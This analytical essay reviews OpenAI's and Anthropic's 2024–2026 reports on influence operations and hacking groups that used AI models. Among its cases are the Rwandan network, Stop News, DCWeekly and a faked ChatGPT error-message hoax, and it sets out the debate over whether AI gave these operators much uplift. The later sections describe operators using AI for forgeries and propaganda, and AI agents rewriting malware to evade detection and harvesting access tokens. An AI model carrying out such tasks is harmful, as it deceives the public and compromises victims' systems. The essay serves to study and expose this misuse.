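Storm-2035 is the only one of the eight that comes close to being state-linked. Microsoft called its websites "Iran-run", but neither Microsoft nor OpenAI named an agency behind them. OpenAI attributed none of the other seven to a government, though the Rwandan network and Stop News both took a government's side.

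The Breakout Scale suits some of these cases badly. A spammer needs a few people to click, and OpenAI could not see how many did for Bet Bot. Tort Report needed to convince only the platforms' moderators, so a better test is whether the platforms removed the videos and posts. OpenAI found all of them still online.

#### The hoax

The item that spread furthest was a fake story about AI. On 18 June 2024, an account on X posted what looked like an error message showing that a Russian propagandist had run out of ChatGPT credits. The message included an instruction in Russian to argue for the Trump administration in English. OpenAI established that its models could not have produced the message, which contained invalid code and the wrong model name. Someone had apparently written it by hand. The same account had earlier used OpenAI's models to start arguments about motorcycles, fantasy games and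 whether the Earth is flat, with no consistent politics.

The original post got only five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times further, moved to LinkedIn and Reddit, and led journalists to contact OpenAI. OpenAI rated the joke at the upper end of Category 3 and thought it would have reached Category 4 if mainstream media had amplified it. The company attributed its appeal partly to a belief that Russian trolls are sometimes laughably inept. The joke was also plausible because, less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that the operators of a real operation, Bad Grammar, had published a model's refusals on Telegram.

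#### Stop News

Meta had exposed part of Stop News before OpenAI investigated it. The operators ran websites that posed as news outlets, mixing criticism of Ukraine and France with harmless items about sport and culture. They also wrote advertising copy for businesses around St Petersburg, which suggested that they worked for a marketing firm that sold propaganda as one of its services. They illustrated many articles and tweets with brightly coloured pictures from DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, apparently to attract attention. Even so, most of the operation's accounts on X had fewer than 100 followers, and Meta counted 2,100 followers across Facebook and Instagram.

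OpenAI nevertheless rated Stop News Category 3, because real organisations seemed to have agreed to work with it. Notices announcing "information partnerships" with the fake outlets appeared on the websites of several organisations, including a Welsh school, a Yorkshire church and a Californian business association. OpenAI couldn't tell how the operators had arranged them.

A later investigation suggests that the operators had not arranged the partnerships. VIGINUM, a French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, examined them in a joint report with British and EU officials. The report was mainly about African Initiative, which EEAS's *African initiative* (2025) describes as a Russian news agency operating in Africa. VIGINUM and other researchers found that the operators had probably exploited flaws in the partners' websites to add the notices without permission. OpenAI accepted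 this in October 2025 and lowered the rating to Category 2. The hoax is now the only case in the 2024 update rated above Category 2.

By then Stop News had resumed. Its operators used ChatGPT to write scripts for an AI newsreader and made the newsreader's image with another company's tools. The newsreader's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, many more than anything OpenAI had recorded for the operation in 2024. But OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

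#### The Rwandan network

OpenAI found this network through *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024), a Clemson University report on accounts that supported President Paul Kagame and his party. A member of the Clemson team wrote on AllAfrica that at least 464 accounts had flooded online discussion of "Rwanda Classified", a series of investigative articles about the suspicious death of a government critic.

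Before Rwanda's July election, the operators used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments in English, French and Kinyarwanda, and posted thousands of them on X. Some accounts posted hundreds of tweets an hour. No post OpenAI found had more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. But the operators may have cared more about the hashtags in the posts, which can carry a message to people who follow none of the accounts. Some of these hashtags reached the top ten trends in Rwanda.

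OpenAI could not determine how much the network had contributed to this, because genuine supporters used the same hashtags. The ruling party's official account, with more than 300,000 followers, repeatedly posted one of the hashtags. To measure the network's share, an investigator would need X's data on every post with the hashtag and on how X ranks trends.

The volume of posts also made the network easier to spot. A model can reword a message many times, but there are only so many ways to praise one party in a tweet, and after thousands of attempts the posts resembled each other. When OpenAI banned the operators, they opened new ChatGPT accounts, which OpenAI also closed. Forbidden Stories' *The Kagame regime has maintained its disinformation habit* reports that one of the accounts Clemson had identified posted pictures made with Grok, the AI model built into X.

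### The hacking cases

The three hacking groups had suspected or reported links to states, or worked from countries whose governments run such groups. SweetSpecter, which OpenAI suspected of being based in China, emailed OpenAI employees a malicious attachment, but the company's security systems blocked the emails. CyberAv3ngers, which earlier reports had tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, attacks industrial equipment such as the controls of water systems, and it asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of such devices. STORM-0817, an Iranian group, wanted help with spying software for Android phones and with a tool for collecting Instagram data, which it seems to have tested on a journalist critical of the Iranian government. OpenAI sorted these requests using categories Microsoft had proposed in February, and again concluded that the models offered only limited help beyond what public tools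 already provided. As in February, it did not measure whether the groups worked faster. Investigators also learned from STORM-0817's requests about software and a server that were not yet fully operational.

### The election findings and the count of "more than 20"

The update appeared in a year when more than two billion people were due to vote in 50 countries. OpenAI had found four networks that wrote about elections. The Rwandan network wrote only about elections. Among other topics, Storm-2035 covered the US election, A2Z covered the European Parliament vote in France, and Zero Zeno briefly covered the Indian election. OpenAI placed all four in Category 2 and had not seen any of them go viral or build a lasting audience by using its models.

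This finding covers only operations that used OpenAI's models and that OpenAI detected, and the update came out four weeks before the US election. Microsoft, which looked for AI-generated propaganda from any source, had reached a similar conclusion in August. Nearly all the groups it tracked had tried AI content, but many had gone back to older methods, such as simple edits and putting a trusted organisation's logo on a false claim. Microsoft is OpenAI's partner, so it isn't disinterested, but it used different evidence.

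At the start of the update, and in the accompanying announcement, *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it had *disrupted* more than 20 operations and networks since January. Later in the update, it wrote that it had *published* information about over 20 cases. The published cases add up to 21: five in February, five in May and eleven in October. Storm-2035 appeared in both August and October but is counted only in October. OpenAI may have disrupted more, since it called the October cases a "sample".

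The total also combines very different kinds of activity. Eight of the 21 cases are hacking groups, and the rest include a hoax, a gambling spammer and a scheme for filing abusive complaints. OpenAI had found election content in only four, so it would be wrong to cite the figure as more than 20 attempts to sway elections.

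## Was the uplift really limited? The argument, its critics and later evidence

Throughout 2024, Nimmo defended the same claim in public: AI helped propagandists to write, but it did not find them an audience. In Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*, an NPR story from May, he said that new technology had not solved the operators' oldest difficulty, which was getting people to believe them. In October he told the Washington Post, whose profile of him the Sun Journal carried, that Russia and other countries were largely "experimenting" with AI. His reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

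1. The operations OpenAI found are a fair guide to those it did not find.
2. Likes, shares, replies and follows from real people show roughly how much effect an operation has.
3. In the operations OpenAI found, those reactions stayed close to zero even with AI.
4. So AI added little to the reach of influence operations.

The near-zero reactions to Bad Grammar's Telegram comments support a narrower conclusion about reach. If reactions are a fair sign of audience, AI did very little for the comments' reach, because it cannot have added more people than their whole audience.

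This reasoning does not cover operations that OpenAI missed, or the money and time that operators saved. It also fails when an operation reaches a large audience, because AI could then account for none, some or all of that audience. This second limit did not matter in May 2024, but it did once OpenAI exposed more successful operations in 2026.

### Reception

Most reporters accepted the claim. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) called most of the operations in the May report "feckless efforts", and WIRED ran the headline "Foreign Influence Campaigns Don't Know How to Use AI Yet Either". Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, instead blamed the failures on text itself, telling Dark Reading that fewer people read it and few trust it from an unknown site. He worried more about synthetic images and video. The Stop News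 case in OpenAI's October update counts against his view, since its operators used AI pictures heavily and still had few followers on X.

The October profile described AI as a "dramatic boost" to foreign disinformation, but quoted Nimmo on how little the operations had achieved. It reported that some of his peers thought OpenAI might be minimising the danger, though they also considered his reports essential because X and other companies were doing less about disinformation. Security officials had marked their printed copies of the May report with tabs, which suggests they found it useful too.

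Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Renée DiResta, then research manager of the Stanford Internet Observatory, gave the fullest response from researchers in *Propagandists are using AI too* (2024), an op-ed for MIT Technology Review. They commended OpenAI for disclosing the misuse and for putting impact first. They argued that exaggerating the threat also does damage, because voters who think trolls are behind every post lose trust in elections. They also thought real influencers, whom some governments secretly hire, could have far more impact than AI-powered fakes.

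Goldstein and DiResta wanted disclosure to become the norm across the industry, and they wanted companies to disclose more. OpenAI had published summaries and selected examples. Twitter, before Elon Musk bought it, had regularly released whole sets of posts from state-linked accounts, which let outsiders confirm or refute its findings. Disclosure has spread since Anthropic began publishing threat reports in 2025, but OpenAI's 2026 reports still consist of case studies with selected examples.

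### Operations that OpenAI did not find

Goldstein also warned against generalizing from the first report. "We should not over-index on OpenAI's most recent report," he told GZERO Media in *Generative influence*, because nobody knew which operations remained undiscovered or how other actors would use AI. Nimmo had conceded much the same when he briefed reporters.

It is harder to tell whether the operations OpenAI missed were likely to be more successful than the ones it caught. Clumsy operators, such as those who publish a chatbot's refusal message, are easier to catch, so the sample probably contains too many of them. But successful operations are hard to hide because large audiences attract journalists and other investigators, although outsiders can easily miss that an operation used AI.

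OpenAI also sees a smaller share of this activity than it used to. In October 2025 it reported that it was increasingly finding actors who appeared to use several AI models. It has described a Chinese strategy for covert online operations that emphasises Chinese open-weight models, which operators can run on their own computers. No AI company can read the prompts given to models run this way, and the operators who choose them may be more careful than others.

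### A company reporting on its own product

Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, said in the October profile that Nimmo "works for a corporation" and has "certain incentives to downplay the impact". OpenAI's valuation had just reached $157 billion, and some policymakers feared that its products would help foreign governments confuse American voters.

Much of the 2024 evidence, such as the published domains and posts, does not depend on trusting OpenAI. Meta reported small followings for STOIC's pages, and DFRLab found few mentions of the Qatar campaign's hashtags. Linvill's own team had exposed the Rwandan network before OpenAI investigated it.

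Outsiders could not check the prompts or how many operations OpenAI had found but left out of its reports. A company could understate the problem by choosing which cases to publish, without falsifying any likes. It is somewhat reassuring that in October 2026 OpenAI published a case with a far higher impact rating than any in the 2024 reports.

A company's interests can also push it to exaggerate. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One posed as ordinary Americans who blamed data centers for higher electricity bills. The other criticised US tariffs and technology policy, and was linked to X accounts that falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had been compromised. OpenAI depends on data centers, so it benefits if the public associates opposition to them with a foreign government.

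OpenAI acknowledged that concern about energy prices already existed and that the debate was legitimate. It found little authentic engagement with either campaign and put the activity on X in Category 1, the lowest on the Breakout Scale. It still called the targeting "significant" because of what it revealed about Chinese operators' intentions. Without the impact rating, the title might leave readers more alarmed.

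### What the Breakout Scale misses

The second premise, that visible reactions reflect an operation's effect, has drawn the most technical criticism. Anthropic's influence-as-a-service case of April 2025 involved about a hundred political personas and no viral posts. The company concluded that investigators needed new frameworks for operations built on "relationship building and community integration". A persona that spends months becoming a trusted member of a small group might never write a popular post.

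The 2026 paper *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* quotes this passage and proposes a framework to fill the gap. The framework also considers how far an operation has worked its way into a community, the information contained in the models themselves, and conversations between individuals and AI, where a chatbot can mislead someone in private without leaving likes or shares for investigators to count.

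OpenAI had the same difficulty with a case it called "Vague Focus". It rated the public side of that operation at the low end of Category 2, but had too little evidence to assess the impact of its social engineering and other covert work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a more serious example, in which an operation cloned a real activist's account and used it to talk to his contacts inside Iran. The operation needed to deceive only a few people, and anyone it deceived could have been in danger.

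Anthropic's report also shows that high engagement figures can be misleading. An Istanbul company built a platform for use in Malaysian politics. The platform managed about a thousand fake X accounts and let users set how many artificial views each target should receive. Someone requested a million views for the prime minister's account. The platform's dashboard recorded millions of likes and views for one official, but Anthropic could not verify those figures.

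Different investigators may also apply the scale differently. Anthropic put a one-man fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category 3 because matching videos had appeared on several channels and platforms, although it found no evidence that they had reached anyone beyond those accounts. Nimmo's definition of Category 3 requires several communities to share the content on each platform, so Category 2 seems a better fit.

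Nimmo designed the scale to compare how far content spreads, and it does that reasonably well for operations aimed at a large audience. Most of the 2024 operations were, since their operators posted in public and tried to look popular. The criticism therefore barely weakens OpenAI's findings about Doppelganger or Bad Grammar. It matters more for attempts to frighten or befriend a few people, which are easier with models that can hold long conversations.

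### DCWeekly and the cost of production

The best evidence on productivity comes from *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues, 2025), which studied DCWeekly.org, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site changed its methods while researchers could still collect its whole output.

Before 20 September 2023, the site copied articles from other outlets, mainly the far-right Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the source's name with its own. After that date, its articles had new wording but the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories published elsewhere that day, many of them by Fox News and Russian state media. An article from the first day of the change included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other leaked notes showed that the operators told the model which political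 slant to use and had it score articles for importance, presumably to help them choose which to rewrite.

The researchers used 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 to compare output before and after the operators adopted AI. Output had fallen in the two months before the switch, which would have exaggerated the increase, so they used the busier period before that as their baseline. Daily output was still 2.4 times as high after the switch. A separate test for a sudden jump in weekly output at the switch confirmed the increase.

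They also tried to measure whether the site covered a wider range of subjects. They used a statistical model to estimate what share *p* of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy, H = −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero for an article on one topic and rises as the article spreads across several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But this average measures how mixed the individual articles are, not how varied the site is, so a site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score zero. The stronger evidence for a wider range is that the site began drawing on mainstream and Russian-language sources, which the language model could translate and slant.

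To test whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it, and analysed 880 responses. In both sets, people who read an article were more likely to agree with its main point than people who had not read it. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible whether the articles came from before or after the switch.

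The study is good evidence that AI increased the site's productivity without an obvious loss of quality, which fits what OpenAI conceded in May 2024. But it is a limited measure of uplift. The operators may have hired people or changed other things in September 2023, and the researchers didn't know how much the operators spent or how long an article took to produce. Because the researchers counted articles rather than visitors, the study also does not establish that AI brought the site more readers.

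However, it exposes a weakness in judging AI by the reactions to AI-written posts. DCWeekly did reach a large audience, most famously with a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of Congress. The operators had carefully crafted about a dozen such stories, and Wack and colleagues think the rewritten news was mainly a backdrop that made the site look like a real newspaper. It could serve that purpose even if few people reacted to it. If it helped readers trust the yacht story, AI contributed to that story's reach, and likes on the rewritten articles wouldn't measure this contribution.

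The case also illustrates Goldstein's concern. The operators used an OpenAI model, and a story that members of Congress repeat meets the definition of Category 5, yet DCWeekly is not among the 21 cases OpenAI published in 2024. An exposed site is also easier to replace when its content costs little to produce. After the BBC and Clemson exposed DCWeekly in December 2023, several new sites using the same methods appeared over the next few months.

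### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Nimmo still held his original view after almost two years of reports. In an interview with EUvsDisinfo, the EU's project for tracking Russian disinformation, he again described "evolution rather than revolution" and said that a convincing article reaches no one without a distribution network. Spamouflage and Doppelganger were still active. He thought the biggest change of the past decade was that more people were investigating influence operations. AI made investigators as well as propagandists more productive, and Nimmo estimated that it let him analyse social media accounts roughly 100 times faster than by hand.

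The operations exposed in the second half of 2026 put his view under more strain, because some of them reached real audiences.

| Operation | What the models did | What people and older methods did | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Promotional posts and replies; posts for one Telegram channel and logos for a dozen | Built a fake expert institute with copied research | Low 3 |
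| Radio operation in the Central African Republic (Russia) | Scripts, posts, staff contracts and staff assessments | Ran an established radio station and supplied the talking points | 4 |
| "Dark Clark" (Russia) | Mostly reports to superiors; some forged documents and scripts | Ran a front research center with local staff; sent a fake official email | 5 |
| "Bogus Bylines" articles (Iran) | Improved articles and wrote pitches to editors | Placed the articles in real outlets under invented names | 4 |
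| "Bogus Bylines" comments (Iran) | Wrote comments in batches | Posted them on social media | 2 |

OpenAI exposed the Burke Institute in August. The institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere, some of them under the wrong author's name. OpenAI's models wrote none of the articles on the site. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for posts promoting the site, which got few views even though the operators' Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The investigation began with those posts, which supports Katrina Mulligan's case for pursuing clumsy activity early.

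A Russian-speaking operator used Anthropic's model, Claude, to prepare material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the Central African Republic. Russia's Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. Claude made it easier to fill the airtime and manage the staff, but the station already had an audience. Anthropic found the same pattern across the nine influence operations in its September report. Most drew little authentic engagement, and the widest reach came through state media.

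In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described the first Category 5 operation the company had disrupted. The Russian operators of "Dark Clark" ran a supposed research center in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima while posing as an education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

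AI's part in this success is uncertain. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to report to their superiors, and local employees apparently did much of the center's published research. But the operators also used it to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that at least some of the campaign's false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. AI-written forgeries may therefore have helped, but they were hardly necessary, since Secondary Infektion's leaked documents had reached a British party leader before ChatGPT existed.

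The Iranian operation is a harder case for Nimmo's argument. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States, then pitched them to editors as the work of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of them. The operators' social media comments, written with the same models, got few reactions. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) likewise reports that, among the campaigns OpenAI examined, those that targeted established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

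That contrast supports what Nimmo had said about distribution, but it also shows that the quality of writing can affect distribution. An editor decides what reaches an outlet's readers and is more likely to accept fluent copy. Linvill told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians produce language that "looked and felt and read authentic", to the point that legitimate outlets published it. If he is right, AI did add to their reach. But a hired copy editor could have supplied the same English, and not every placement needed an editor's approval. One of the personas posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff do not review posts before publication.

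OpenAI wrote that both 2026 operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Its argument in May 2024 was different: the near absence of an audience limited what AI could have contributed. The newer argument requires OpenAI to show how the work was divided between people and models, but its records cover only the part that passed through its own service.

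### The hacking cases

Later evidence weakens the February 2024 conclusion about hackers more than the one about propagandists. In 2024 the state-linked groups mostly used AI for research, translation and simple scripts. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rewrote and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. In a criminal operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours.

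None of the attacks depended on a wholly new technique. But Anthropic found individuals attacking many victims in campaigns that would have required several skilled people a year earlier. This is a productivity gain for a well-staffed government agency, but it amounts to a new capability for someone working alone.

Anthropic defines this uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. Speed and scale are kinds of productivity, while depth is closer to new capability. The evidence includes breaches that took two or three hours and single operators who handled dozens of victims at once. Anthropic compares these with what such attacks used to require, not with similar attackers working without AI over the same period, so its estimates depend on its investigators' knowledge of earlier attacks. It set out this approach for hacking.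 It rated the influence operations it reported on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far their content spread but not how much work Claude saved.
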